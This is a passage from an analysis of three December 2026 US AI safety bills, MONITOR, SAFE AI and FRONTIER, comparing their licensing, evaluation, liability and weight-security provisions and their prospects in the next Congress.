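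All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the department that the Romney group chose for S. 5616. Each would also give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues' comparison shows where they differ:

| Bill | Government approval required before every release? | Who would evaluate models? | Republican sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Yes | Independent organizations | No |
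| SAFE AI | No, but models must meet federal safety standards | Government staff working inside AI companies | Yes |
| FRONTIER | No, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | No |

Only MONITOR would bring back the license. SAFE AI may still be stricter, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. That testing partly addresses MIRI's objection to the 2024 framework.

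SAFE AI would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies, but S. 2938 did not include that. SAFE AI would go beyond all the earlier proposals by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

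The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. S. 5616 gave its new office just a year to write most of its rules, at a time when companies released models much less often.

FRONTIER shows how much the politics of state laws changed in six months. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had released a broader draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" laws including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In July, they introduced part of the draft as the first FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent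 audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy praised it for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards. Leaving those laws in place removes the safety groups' main objection, but also what the industry most wanted from a federal law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

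#### Weight security in the new bills

The July version of FRONTIER dealt with theft more directly than either of Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, it would have treated unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. That would have closed the gap in the state laws, which require a report only after a death or injury. But a reporting requirement does not itself prevent theft, and S. 5616 went further by having a federal agency choose the security standards.

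The November announcement of SAFE AI promises safety frameworks and incident reports but does not mention model weights. The bill would let the government set safety standards, which could include security if the final text defines safety broadly enough. The important detail in MONITOR is whether the regulator could refuse approval because a developer's security was poor. The 2024 framework required a license and mentioned theft but did not connect the two.

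#### The next Congress

Schiff introduced MONITOR only a month before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The bill will almost certainly lapse, as S. 5616 did, and S. 2938 will lapse too unless the Senate acts first. Schiff is in a better position than Romney was, because Schiff will still be in the Senate and his party will control it. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, which would normally go to Cantwell. She also held it in December 2024, when S. 5616 reached her committee too late to be considered.

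To enact a bill, the new majority will still need 60 Senate votes to end debate and Trump's signature. Only one of the three bills, SAFE AI, has a Republican sponsor, and it does not require a license.
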